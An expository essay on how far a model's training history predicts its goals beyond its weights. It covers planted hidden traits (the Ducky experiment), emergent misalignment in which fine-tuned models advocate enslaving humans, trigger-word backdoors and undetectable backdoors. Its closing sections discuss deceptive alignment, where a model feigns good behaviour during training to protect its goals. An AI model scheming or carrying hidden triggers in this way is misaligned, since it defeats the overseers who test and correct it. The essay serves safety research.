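# How much a model's training history predicts its current goals beyond its weights

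## Weights, training history and goals

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by running the network on examples and adjusting them slightly after each batch. Someone who wants to know what the network will do can examine the network itself, for instance by asking it questions, or can ask how its developers trained it. The two kinds of evidence overlap, since the training produced the network. How much the training record adds to what the network itself can show matters for AI safety, because the most worrying traits may be ones that no test has yet revealed.

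*Behavioral Couplings* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes two models that scored similarly on tests but responded differently to the same further training. The researchers trained one copy of Alibaba's language model Qwen3.5-9B on ordinary web text mixed with 1,000 machine-written documents about an invented character, Ducky, who explains science like a playful rubber duck and also talks people out of their friendships. They did not train a second copy on these documents. Both copies scored zero on questions designed to bring out the hostility to friendship, and the extra training left results on standard mathematics and knowledge tests largely unchanged. The researchers then trained both copies on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only the rubber-duck style. The copy previously trained on the Ducky documents began urging users to let their friendships drift away, while the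 other picked up only the style.

A buyer choosing between the two original copies has little reason to care about the documents if they plan to use the model unchanged for the kinds of questions already tested, but strong reason to care if they plan to adapt it for a children's science website.

Buyers often cannot find out a model's training history. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documentation of 41 model releases with downloadable weights against 24 criteria for disclosing pretraining, the long first phase of training. All 41 listed their training stages, but only three adequately broke down their data by subject, and the average release met about nine criteria. Even a good breakdown by subject would probably not reveal a small set of documents on one topic, such as a thousand documents about a duck.

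### How training sets the weights

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The weights and the input together determine those probabilities. A sampling procedure then picks a token and adds it to the text, and the computation runs again.

Training begins with a measure of error, the loss L. For a language model the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, averaged over many tokens. A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of about 1.39, and a probability of 0.5 gives about 0.69. The training program next computes the gradient ∇L, a list with one entry per weight: how steeply the loss would rise if that weight alone went up a little. Then it moves every weight a short way in the direction that lowers the loss:

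w(t+1) = w(t) − η∇L

w(t) stands for all the weights after t steps, and the learning rate η scales the size of each step. Suppose a network has a single weight w, currently 1, and its loss is L = (w − 3)². The slope is −4, so with η = 0.1 the new weight is 1 − 0.1 × (−4) = 1.4, and the loss falls from 4 to 2.56. A real training step updates billions of weights at once, using a gradient averaged over a batch of examples.

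Nothing enters this rule except the current weights, the current batch and the learning rate. An example from last week can influence today's step only through the place where it left the weights. Most real optimizers, the programs that carry out the update, keep some memory besides. AdamW, a common one, stores two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient g and one of its square:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g  and  v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

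The optimizer then moves the weight by roughly −ηm/√v and shrinks it slightly towards zero. The average m is the optimizer's momentum, which keeps the weights moving in the direction that recent gradients have in common. With β₁ = 0.9, a gradient from twenty steps ago still has about 12% of its initial influence on m. These averages are part of the training run's state, but they are not weights, and the model can answer questions without them.

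### The parts of a training history

A model's training history is everything that produced its weights. One recent run has a nearly complete public record. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with 1.61 billion weights. The researchers released the model with its data, its code and a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) for every hundred training steps.

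| Part of the history | What it covers | In OPEN-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | The values before the first step | Random draws from a bell curve around zero, with standard deviation 0.02, cut off at two standard deviations |
| Data | The texts the model trains on | 400 billion tokens: about 80% web text, 12% code, 8% science and mathematics |
| Data order | Which text comes when | Random number generators, started from the seed, choose the source of each document and shuffle the files and documents |
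| Optimizer settings | The update rule and its constants | AdamW, with a learning rate that climbs to 0.00045 over 667 steps and then sinks to a tenth of that |
| Optimizer memory | The stored momentum and its companion average | Two numbers per weight, saved so that others can replay a step exactly |
| Seed | The number that fixes the random choices | 42 |

The run took 80,957 steps. Ten of them changed nothing, because the program skipped the update after two batches with abnormally large gradients.

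The recipe is the part of the training history that a developer chooses and can repeat, excluding the seed. Repeating the recipe does not reproduce the same weights, and on ordinary hardware even reusing the seed may not. Computers round after every addition, so (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c) in the last digits, and different chips add long sums in different orders. Donaghy and colleagues prevented this variation by forcing every machine to use the same order of operations, at roughly five times the cost of a normal run. Hardly anyone else does this, so for most models even the developer's own files fit a range of possible runs, only one of which produced the released network.

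OPEN-1B stopped after pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text. Models that people talk to go through several more stages. For Instella-MoE, Liu, Ranjan and colleagues published a checkpoint from each stage (*Instella-MoE Technical Report*, 2026). Pretraining covered 7.1 trillion tokens, followed by mid-training on about 100 billion tokens of science and reasoning material, and then training on longer documents. The next stages were supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and preference optimization, in which it learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The last stage included reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training strengthens whatever scores highly. Fine-tuning in general means further training of an already trained model, usually on a smaller and more specific dataset.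 The checkpoint it starts from is the base model for that round.

A training history can branch. During mid-training, the Instella team trained several variants on different data mixtures and merged the resulting checkpoints into one. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) call the whole branching record the "model flow", and they released theirs with the data for each stage. For the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model, everything up to the end of long-document training took about 47 days, and the stages that turned the result into an assistant took about nine.

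### Dispositions and goals

A disposition here means what a model would do across a stated range of inputs, including inputs nobody has tried. The range must be stated because the same model may be polite to every customer and rude to every rival chatbot. Tests only sample from that range. Hahm and colleagues asked a model ten questions ten times each and had another model judge whether each answer showed the trait. A score of zero out of a hundred independent answers would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Ten answers to the same question are less informative than ten answers to different ones, so the real uncertainty is larger. The score is also not direct evidence about other kinds of questions.

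A goal is a disposition to bring about one kind of outcome by varied means in varied situations. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes a classic psychology test for telling a goal from a habit. A rat learns to run to the place in a maze where there is water, and the experimenter then moves the water. If the rat soon stops running to the old place, its goal was the water, but if it keeps going there, it has a habit.

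With some care, a network's goals can be inferred from how it behaves when its surroundings change. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, walk through small mazes drawn in text. Rotating or mirroring a maze made no significant difference to its performance. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and got through every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, which is closer to what a habit would produce. The researchers warn that a model may have a goal but lack the skill to reach it, and that it may behave well for a while because good behaviour happens to serve some other goal. The goal in these mazes also came from the instructions. A goal that training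 has left in the weights, and that no instruction mentions, is harder to identify, and most experiments on training history measure dispositions that fall short of a goal.

### What there is to predict

"What will this model do?" can refer to three different things, and the Ducky experiment has a number for each.

Behaviour is easiest to predict on familiar inputs. If future questions resemble those already asked, the test results serve as the forecast, which for Ducky was zero.

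The same weights can produce different behaviour on untried inputs. Hahm and colleagues instructed the document-trained model to explain science like a rubber duck, without mentioning friendship. The model then discouraged friendships in 45% of its answers, although its weights had not changed since the earlier test that gave zero. For two other invented characters, the hidden trait appeared in 47% and 56% of answers. A model that had not been trained on the documents showed none of the three traits under the same instructions.

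Behaviour after further training concerns weights that do not exist yet. Fine-tuning on the harmless half of a character brought out the other half in 23% to 93% of answers, depending on the character and on which of two models the researchers used. A forecast of this kind has to name the further training as well as the model. It can also concern how quickly a network learns. Hofmann and Mäder (2026), in *When does a network's training history predict its future learning*, copy a network, train the copy for K = 100 steps on a new task, and record the average drop in loss,

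Y = (1/K) Σ (L₀ − Lₖ),

where L₀ is the loss before the first of these steps and Lₖ the loss after step k. Two networks with the same loss today can have quite different values of Y.

### Emergent misalignment

Much of the later work on predicting dispositions starts from an experiment that Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe and extend in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security hole. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also began to assert that AI should enslave humans and to give violent advice to people with ordinary problems. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile to human interests, compared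 with 0% for the original GPT-4o. The researchers named this effect emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce it, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the users in the training examples had asked for security holes, for instance for teaching. In another variant, the model gave misaligned answers only when the user's message contained a particular trigger, such as a certain word.

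The experiment is a good test of how useful a training record is, because the fine-tuning record was complete and short enough to read. It contained only code, yet the result surprised researchers in the field. The control with the teaching requests used identical code, but a sentence or two of context changed the effect.

The size and reach of the effect are less certain. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that Betley and colleagues chose their main questions after seeing which ones gave interesting answers, and that the rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of twelve open models showed it with both seeds tried, and three more showed it with only one. In one stark example, a model fine-tuned on secure code completed "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would"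 with "end the friendship", while the same model fine-tuned on insecure code described hunting the person down with a gun. Betley and colleagues regard the pattern as diffuse harmfulness rather than the pursuit of a goal.

### Three questions about history

Three questions about a model's past are easily confused. One is whether the history shaped the model. For Ducky, the comparison copy shows that it did, because the documents caused the difference between the two.

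Recovering the history from the finished model is much harder. A person with only the weights would have to find the rubber-duck style by luck or a very wide search, and would then know that two traits go together but not which texts linked them.

The remaining question is whether the training history adds anything to an inspection, meaning any limited examination of the finished network, such as a set of behavioural tests, a reading of its internal activity or a short burst of further training. Hofmann and Mäder observe that many studies have shown lasting effects of early training without asking this. A lasting effect can be fully visible in the current network, in which case the history adds nothing to the prediction. How much the history adds therefore depends on the inspection. The Ducky documents would add a great deal to a list of plain questions about friendship, since they name both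 the hidden trait and the style that brings it out. They would add much less for an inspector who had already tried the style and seen nearly half the answers turn against friendship. They would add nothing about current behaviour for an inspector who could compute the model's response to every possible input.

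## Why weights fix behaviour and history can still help predict it

If an inspector who can compute a network's every response has nothing to learn from the training record about current behaviour, perhaps nobody who has the weights needs the record. The argument runs:

1. A goal is a disposition to behave in certain ways.
2. A network's behaviour depends only on its weights, its input and the procedure that samples its output.
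3. Once someone knows the weights, therefore, the training history gives no further information about behaviour.
4. Training history is therefore useless to anyone who has the weights.

Information theory has a compact way of writing step 3. Let B be the network's behaviour on a stated range of inputs, W its weights and H its training history. The conditional mutual information I(B;H|W) measures, in bits, how much learning H would on average reduce uncertainty about B for someone who already knew W. (One bit is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin.) Step 3 amounts to

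I(B;H|W) = 0,

which means that the weights screen off the history from the behaviour.

A shuffled pack of cards works the same way. The shuffle determines which card comes next, but a video of the shuffle is useless to a player who can see the order of the whole pack, though it might greatly help one who has glimpsed only a few cards. Likewise, the equation can hold even if history shaped every weight, as long as history affects behaviour only through the weights.

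The first three steps survive scrutiny with some repairs, but the last one does not follow from them.

### Goals that depend on the past

The view that goals are dispositions is an old one. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) trace one version to the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, for whom desiring an outcome means being disposed to do whatever would tend to produce it if one's beliefs were true. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) holds that anything has beliefs and desires if people can reliably predict its behaviour across many situations by treating it as a rational agent.

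On Dennett's view, a system's connections to the world also matter. A thermostat's inner state is about a boiler because the thermostat controls a boiler, and if the same mechanism were wired to a water tank, its state would be about water. But these are present connections, not past ones. Dennett adds that the more ways a device can sense and act, the fewer environments it would work in, so its inner organisation nearly determines what its states are about. Theories that require particular internal representations are also compatible with the argument, since the weights and the input fix the network's internal activity as well as its output.

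Other philosophers think that a creature's past partly makes its desires what they are. Donald Davidson published the best-known example in 1987, and the blog Language Log reprints the passage in *Retraction Watch*. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson is standing nearby. It reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into his exact physical replica. The replica, Swampman, walks off, greets Davidson's friends in English and seems to write philosophy articles. "No one can tell the difference," Davidson writes, but he insists that there is one. For example, Swampman appears to recognise the friends but cannot.

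The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes a family of theories, called teleosemantics, that go further. They hold that what a mental state is about depends on functions, and that a thing's function is whatever past selection favoured it for. A pineal gland that cannot secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it, because earlier pineal glands were selected for doing so. Swampman's brain has no history of selection, so on these theories it has no functions, and Swampman has no beliefs or desires.

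These theories are appealing partly because they explain how mistakes are possible. If a mental state simply meant whatever caused it, and crumpled paper blowing down the street set off someone's "cat" state, the state would mean "cat or crumpled paper" and the person would not be mistaken. On a selection-history theory, the state means "cat" because it was selected for responding to cats, so the person is mistaken about the crumpled paper. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, give this as one motive for including history in theories of meaning.

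Many people find it incredible that Swampman wants nothing. Defenders of teleological theories answer that intuition is a poor guide to what desires are, just as a liquid with different chemistry would not be water even if everyone mistook it for water. Some critics argue that science should classify things by what they can do, and Swampman can do whatever Davidson could. The encyclopedia's answer is that biologists do not classify things this way, since they still count the failed kidneys of people on dialysis as kidneys. The philosopher Nicholas Shea takes a middle position, which *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) recommends for thinking about AI. For Shea, Swampman's states mean nothing definite at first, but they acquire meaning as he interacts with his surroundings and learns from success and failure.

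Unlike Swampman, a trained network has a past that resembles selection. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) treats training as artificial selection, in which a configuration of weights gets its function from its role in lowering the loss. It is less clear whether predicting text can give a network functions that concern the world beyond text, and *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) finds it hard to locate any such function in pretraining. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) argues that a model's task depends on how it was trained. On this view, a model that has only been pretrained has the task of producing probable text, while one that has also learned from human ratings can have the task of giving true answers, because the truth of its earlier answers helped cause its present dispositions.

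Suppose two networks have identical weights, but one was only pretrained, while the other happened to reach the same weights through pretraining followed by human ratings for accuracy. In an example from Williams, Poland then moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, and for a while most people still write "Warsaw". Both networks answer "Warsaw" with the same probability. By Williams's criterion, the first network has succeeded because "Warsaw" is still the most likely word, and the second has failed because the answer is no longer accurate. On a purely dispositional theory, the two networks have the same goals. Both sides expect the networks to give the same answers.

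The choice of theory can change how researchers score an experiment. Williams discusses one in which Chen and colleagues altered the internal activity of two language models while the models processed the name of a city. They pushed the activity away from the pattern that matched the city's true coordinates, and the models then became worse at naming its country. Both models had only gone through pretraining, so Williams would score their answers by how probable they were as text instead of by how many were true. The models' outputs would be the same under either scoring rule.

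Philosophers who agree that history matters can still disagree about what it makes a creature want. The encyclopedia retells a story by Paul Pietroski about the kimu, colour-blind creatures among whom a mutation produces a brain state that responds to red. Kimu with the mutation enjoy the sensation, so each morning they climb a hill to see something red, such as the sunrise. This happens to take them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Ruth Millikan's theory, the brain state represents the absence of snorf, because that absence is why using the state helped the kimu survive. On Karen Neander's theory, it represents red, because the kimu could never detect snorf and selection cannot favour a sensitivity that does not exist.

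The kimu climb either to escape predators or to see red. Pietroski points out that if someone planted a red flag in a crowd of snorf, their predators, the kimu would eagerly join them. Millikan can accept this prediction and keep her account of what the brain state means.

The same dispute could arise about a network. Suppose human raters rewarded true answers, but the resulting weights make the network favour confident wording, which usually accompanied the truth during training. Millikan's approach would suggest that the network aims at truth, and Neander's that it aims at confident wording. An engineer who knows what the weights do will expect confident falsehoods whichever account is right.

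Let G stand for a goal in this historical sense. Networks with the same weights can differ in G, so I(G;H|W) can be greater than zero even though I(B;H|W) is zero. We can then learn something about a network's goals from its history that we can't learn from its weights, but that knowledge does not improve any forecast of what the network will do. It can even mislead a forecaster, because a thing can have a function without being disposed to perform it. On a teleological theory, a network that lies despite training for honesty may still have honesty as a goal, just as a pineal gland that secretes no melatonin still has the function of secreting it.

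In *Get Real* (1994), Dennett dismisses Swampman by comparing the case to a cow giving birth to something that matches a shark atom for atom, and suggests that a biologist would think the question of what to call it was a joke. He cares about which structures and behaviours reliably go together in the actual world. Identical networks do not arise there by coincidence. If each weight took up 16 bits, the probability that a file of random numbers would match the weights of OPEN-1B, the openly documented model with 1.61 billion weights, would be one in 2 to the power of about 26 billion. For forecasting, we can therefore treat goals as dispositions and set aside the historical sense.

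### What else behaviour depends on

Only weights, input and sampling matter when a model answers a single question, but many AI systems do more than that. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss a simulated town called Smallville, in which each inhabitant has a text file that describes its occupation, relationships and goals and stores its memories. A program feeds the relevant parts of the file to a language model, GPT-3.5, which writes the inhabitant's plans. One inhabitant, whose file included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, went round the whole town inviting the others and asking what activities they would like. The model used the same weights for every inhabitant, so even a thorough inspection of them would not have shown which one was going to throw a party.

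The file is part of the model's input, so the claim still holds for each separate run. Over a simulated week, though, the system's behaviour depends on a file that grows and changes, so forecasting that behaviour requires the file as well as the weights.

The optimizer's memory can also matter for forecasts about further training. Suppose a network has one weight, currently 1, and a simplified optimizer that moves the weight by −ηm, where m is its momentum and η is 0.1. The next batch has a gradient of zero, so the optimizer multiplies m by 0.9. If m was 0.5, it becomes 0.45 and the weight moves to 0.955. If m was −0.5, the weight moves to 1.045. Two saved runs with identical weights can therefore have different weights after the next step. This matters to a developer who resumes an interrupted run. A buyer who fine-tunes a downloaded model usually starts with an empty optimizer memory, so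 the difference disappears.

Deployment affects which inputs a model receives. A company may put standing instructions in front of every conversation, and different instructions can bring out different behaviour from the same weights, as the rubber-duck instruction did with the model trained on the Ducky documents. The training record can also be a clue to the inputs. A company that trains a model on children's science books probably plans to sell it to schools, so someone who has both the weights and the record can better guess which questions it will receive. The record then helps predict what the model will do next month, though someone with the weights doesn't need it to predict how the model would answer a child's question about volcanoes.

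All of these cases call for the same repair. W has to include everything that the system carries forward: its weights, any files it reads and writes, and the optimizer's memory if training is going to resume. The claim also has to be about behaviour on given inputs. If X stands for those inputs, including standing instructions, the corrected equation is

I(B;H|W,X) = 0.

From here on the inputs are fixed and X can drop out of the notation.

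### What a limited inspection misses

The final step of the argument fails because having the weights doesn't mean knowing everything that follows from them. Conditional mutual information is defined as if anyone who has W had already computed all its consequences. But a person who downloads a model has a file of billions of numbers and can run the model on only a limited number of inputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible inputs that are just 20 tokens long.

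Dennett illustrates the difference with a contest between a Martian who can track every particle and an ordinary human. Both watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone. She says hello to someone she calls dear, repeats that he is coming home within the hour with the boss, and asks him to pick up a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will soon pull up with two people in it, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian can make the same prediction without understanding the call, by computing the motion of everything between the office and the house. The human could hardly have made it without understanding the call.

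The number 8,051 has exactly one pair of prime factors, so in the information-theoretic sense anyone who knows the number already knows the factors. Most people would still find it helpful to be told that they are 83 and 97. The difficulty of factoring numbers hundreds of digits long protects much of the world's encrypted traffic. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can plant behaviours in certain kinds of model that no efficient inspection will detect, even with access to the weights and the training data.

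Let S be what an inspector has learned from the network. S is a summary of the weights W, usually a very lossy one. What can history add for someone who knows only S?

The chain rule of information theory gives two ways of splitting up the information that H and W together provide about B for someone who knows S:

I(B;H,W|S) = I(B;W|S) + I(B;H|W,S)

I(B;H,W|S) = I(B;H|S) + I(B;W|H,S)

The last term of the first line is zero. Someone who knows W has nothing to learn about behaviour from H, and knowing a summary of W as well makes no difference. Setting the two right-hand sides equal then gives

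I(B;H|S) = I(B;W|S) − I(B;W|H,S).

Information is never negative, so

**I(B;H|S) ≤ I(B;W|S).**

The right-hand side is the information about behaviour that the weights contain and the inspection missed, and history can add at most that much. The term I(B;W|H,S) in the line above is what would remain hidden from someone who had both the inspection results and the complete history. In the card game, a player who has seen all but the last two cards can learn at most one bit from the video of the shuffle, namely which of the two comes first.

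The inequality limits how much history can add to an inspection, but it doesn't guarantee that history adds anything. A record of how the data files were shuffled, for example, might add nothing even to a very poor inspection. When I(B;W|S) is zero, as it would be for an inspector who can compute every response, history adds nothing, however detailed it is. The screening-off equation is this case with S equal to W.

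A record can also help an inspector choose which tests to run. Someone who has read the Ducky documents will think to ask for the rubber-duck style, and the answers will then come from the weights. The bound still limits what the record can add to the results of the tests the inspector ran, but it does not measure how much worse those tests would have been without the record.

### A thousand models

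An invented example shows how large the effect can be. A registry lists 1,000 models, 500 of which were trained on a suspect set of documents. Of those 500, 100 have a dangerous disposition, compared with only 5 of the other 500. An inspector has a test that detects 60% of the models with the disposition and gives no false positives.

Among the models that saw the documents, the test catches 60 carriers. Of the 440 models that pass, 40 are carriers, so the risk after a pass is 40/440, or 9.1%. In the other group, the test catches 3 carriers. Of the 497 models that pass, 2 are carriers, so the risk is 2/497, or 0.4%. An inspector who knew only that a model had passed would put the risk at 42/937, or about 4.5%, which is about half the true rate for the first group and eleven times the true rate for the second.

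In general, if a share p of a group are carriers and the test catches a share s of carriers, the risk after a pass is

p(1 − s) / (1 − ps).

| Share of carriers caught | Risk after a pass: saw the documents | Risk after a pass: did not |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (no test) | 20% | 1% |
| 60% | 9.1% | 0.4% |
| 95% | 1.2% | 0.05% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

A perfect reading of the weights removes the difference between the groups. An imperfect test shrinks the absolute difference but not the ratio. A model that saw the documents is 20 times as likely to be a carrier as one that did not before any test, and about 24 times as likely after both pass the 95% test. Whether a buyer should still care about the documents after the test depends on the damage a carrier could do. A 1.2% risk might be fine in a tool that suggests film titles but unacceptable in one that runs a hospital's computers.

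The example can also be expressed in bits. Let B be whether a model carries the disposition. Before any test, the record provides an average of 0.083 bits of information about B per model. After the 60% test, 0.247 bits of uncertainty remain. A perfect reading of the weights would remove all of it, so 0.247 bits is the ceiling, I(B;W|S). The record removes 0.035 of those bits, about a seventh. This share is small, even though the record separates a 9.1% risk from a 0.4% risk, because most models in both groups are harmless, and an average over all of them doesn't show how much the record matters for the few harmful ones.

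Suppose the inspector can run a second test on only 440 models, and it catches 60% of the carriers that the first test missed. The second test would find about 24 of the 42 remaining carriers if the inspector used it on the models trained on the documents, but about 12 if the inspector chose at random from the models that had passed.

These figures assume that the first test works equally well on both groups. If the suspect documents included the test's questions with harmless answers, the test might catch only 30 of the 100 carriers in the group trained on them. Then 70 of the 470 models in that group that passed (14.9%) would be carriers. The training record would be evidence about the test's reliability as well as about the models.

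The figures also depend on someone having measured, across many similar models, how often the documents and the disposition occur together. If a new model has no others like it, an inspector has to forecast from its training record using a theory of what training does. Such theories can be wrong, as the surprise over emergent misalignment showed.

### Complete and partial records

The screening-off argument has a mirror image. Suppose that a record really is complete: every text in order, the starting weights or the seed that produced them, the code, the optimizer settings and the exact order in which the chips add their numbers. Training is then a deterministic calculation, and anyone who repeats it will arrive at the same weights. W is a function of H, so

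I(B;W|H) = 0.

Weights are useful even to someone who has a complete training record, because getting from the record to the behaviour means running the whole training again and then studying the resulting network. The reasoning of step 4 wrongly implies that the weights would be useless to that person.

A model's weights and its training history are not quite interchangeable, since different histories can lead to the same weights. When a training program skips the update for a batch, as OPEN-1B's did at ten steps, the text in that batch leaves no trace in the weights and cannot be recovered from them. This loss doesn't matter for current behaviour, because the missing text cannot affect what the network does.

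For human readers, the main advantage of a record is that much of it is readable. A computer can quickly search a collection of documents for the word "duck", but finding the rubber-duck trait in nine billion weights is a research project. Still, nobody can read all of a modern training set. Reading the 400 billion tokens of OPEN-1B at 250 words a minute, without a break, would take more than 2,000 years.

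So in practice the record is a summary too. Call it R: a list of training stages, perhaps a breakdown of the data by subject, perhaps the results of a few searches. Since R comes from H, it cannot be worth more than H, and

I(B;R|S) ≤ I(B;H|S) ≤ I(B;W|S).

A buyer compares a summary of the network with a summary of its training history, and either may leave out the detail that matters. In the emergent misalignment experiment, a model trained on insecure code turned hostile, while another behaved well because its training examples included requests for the security holes. A record that listed only "6,000 examples of insecure code" would correctly describe both models.

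## Path dependence and variation between training runs

Even a record that included all 6,000 examples in full would fit more than one model, because a developer can run the same recipe again with a new seed. The second model may or may not be as hostile as the first. In *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, Hebbar and Hubinger (2022) define path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to details of the training process. They break the idea into eight experimentally testable claims, which they suspect tend to be true together, though they say they have no proof.

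### Eight senses of path dependence

Models trained with the same recipe may behave differently if their seeds differ. Models from two laboratories that follow broadly the same approach may also behave differently because of details in their code. If such details matter, one company's safety tests are poor evidence about another company's model, even when both followed the same published method.

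When runs differ, the differences may be gradual, or the models may fall into a few distinct clusters. Hebbar and Hubinger imagine asking many models five closely related reasoning questions and finding that each model answers either "yes" to all five or "no" to all five. One question would then be enough to identify which kind of model it was. Clusters may also be stable during training. If so, further training would undo a small shift in a half-trained "yes" model's weights towards "no", but a large enough shift would permanently turn it into a "no" model. Some fine-tuned text classifiers seem to form clusters.

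Three of the claims concern the middle of training. If an agent ends up with the wrong goal in half of all runs, someone who pauses a run halfway may or may not be able to tell which goal the agent will end up with. A few special examples added early may or may not affect the finished model. Early training also forms circuits, which are groups of weights that together carry out one computation. If these circuits are still at work at the end, the results of an early inspection remain valid. Hebbar and Hubinger raise the possibility that some efficient, general machinery forms late and replaces most of the earlier circuits, removing any safety properties that depended on them.

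The remaining claim is about inductive bias, which is whatever makes training produce one solution rather than another when both fit the training data equally well. With low path dependence, a forecaster could compare two possible finished networks using a fixed rule, such as favouring the one with fewer connections. With high path dependence, no such rule works, and the forecaster would have to find out which circuits form in the first tenth of training, then which ones form next given those, and so on to the end.

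Hebbar and Hubinger also offer a simpler version, in which they ask how well the half-trained model predicts the finished one, and how well another run of nearly the same recipe predicts it. People who speak of "high" and "low" path dependence usually assume that when one prediction works well, the other works badly. Hebbar and Hubinger leave open whether this is true.

A commenter under their post pointed out that the answers probably differ between training processes. Another expected most of the safety-relevant path dependence to come from reinforcement learning, where a model's behaviour affects what it trains on next. For example, an agent that happens to find its first few coins on the left will go left more often and may never learn what is on the right.

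### Deceptive alignment

Much of the interest in path dependence comes from a debate about deceptive alignment, also called scheming. A deceptively aligned model has its own goals and behaves well in training to keep them from being changed, because it expects to pursue them better later. Its behaviour during training would match an honest model's, so in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), Hubinger asks which of the two training is more likely to produce, and argues the case separately for high and low path dependence.

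If path dependence is high, the order in which a model learns things determines which goals it ends up with. Hubinger supposes that a model first learns rough proxies for the intended goal. In one experiment, an agent trained on a video game in which the gold coin always lay at the edge of the screen learned to run to the edge instead of looking for the coin. A more capable model would also come to understand that it is in training and what its trainers want. Hubinger thinks training is unlikely to perfect the proxy before that point, because each further improvement to a fairly good proxy gains little. Training might instead replace the proxy with the aim of doing what the trainers want, but the model would then need many corrections to learn whose wishes count and where to find them.

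Hubinger thinks a third route is much shorter, in which training keeps the stand-in goal and extends it into the distant future. A model that wants gold coins forever, and knows it is in training, has a reason to do exactly what its trainers want for now. It would immediately score as well as its understanding allowed. Training would then have almost no further effect on its goal, because the model would score equally well whether it wanted coins or stamps.

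With low path dependence, the order of learning doesn't matter, so Hubinger compares the finished networks for simplicity and speed. An honest network has to contain a specification of what the trainers want, or at least of where to find it. A deceptive network can have any simple long-term goal and work out what the trainers want as needed, which makes it simpler but slower. Hubinger thinks simplicity matters more, so he expects deception in this case too. How strongly training favours deception is unknown. If the bias is 10 bits, the odds against an honest model are about a thousand to one, and a developer might overcome them with fairly modest measures. A bias of 10,000 bits would require a fundamentally different way of training.

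If early structure lasts, the best time to inspect a model is before it understands its situation, when it has no reason to hide anything. Notes from that inspection could be more informative than any test of the finished model. If early structure does not last, the notes will be out of date, but researchers can learn about the model by studying other training runs that used the same recipe.

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, distinguishes two meanings of "path dependence". One is that a slightly different run would give an importantly different result. The other is that the result depends on training having to build a model in a certain order instead of jumping straight to the final version. If every run went through the same stages and got stuck in the same place, the outcome would be repeatable but would still depend on the path.

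Carlsmith doubts several steps of Hubinger's argument. Gradient descent follows small changes that improve the score, so it could extend a model's interest in coins from one game to all time only if each small extension helped. Honest goals may also require only a small change, since a model that collects round gold things needs only a slight correction to collect gold coins. On the other hand, many long-term goals would motivate deception, so one of them may well require an even smaller change. Carlsmith compares this to looking for the nearest restaurant in an area with a hundred Chinese restaurants and ten Mexican ones, where the nearest is probably Chinese. However, if the network has a tangle of habits rather than a separate goal, redirecting all of them towards the distant future would be harder than correcting them slightly. Carlsmith also gives more weight than Hubinger to the slowness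 of deceptive networks, and ends up worried but unsure.

Alternatively, the path might not matter. Carlsmith describes a case in which training first produces a schemer and then, because faster networks score better, turns it into a model that simply seeks reward. Knowing when the scheming began would then not help predict what the finished model does. Neither argument rests on experiments with deceptive models, so they don't settle which kind of evidence a developer should collect.

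### Training as approximate sampling

The main theoretical argument for low path dependence treats training as similar to repeatedly drawing random weights and keeping only the networks that do well on the training data. Hubinger cites experiments by Mingard and colleagues, which found that this procedure and gradient descent had fairly similar probabilities of arriving at a particular solution. If that is true in general, the outcome of training depends on the data and on how common each solution is among random networks, and hardly at all on the path training takes.

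Hubinger's other evidence is grokking, in which a network learning arithmetic does poorly on new problems for a very long time and then settles on an exact method. *Same features, different encodings* (2025) compares grokking with ordinary, steady learning on three simple tasks, and reports that networks learned the same features either way but encoded them differently.

Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, gives the sampling picture a formula. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, apply it to a simple solution u and a complex solution v to the same training problem. After n training examples, the logarithm of the odds in favour of u is roughly

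n(L(v) − L(u)) + (λ(v) − λ(u)) log n.

L is the loss per example, and λ measures complexity. A solution has a low λ if the weights can vary a good deal around it without raising the loss.

Suppose the complex solution's loss is 0.001 lower per example, but its λ is 10 higher. With 10,000 examples, its accuracy counts for 10 in the formula and the other solution's simplicity for 92, so the simple solution is overwhelmingly likely. The two are about equally likely at 117,000 examples. With a million, accuracy counts for 1,000 and simplicity for 138, so the complex solution is far more likely. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry about cases where the developers intended the complex solution and the simple one is a crude and dangerous substitute.

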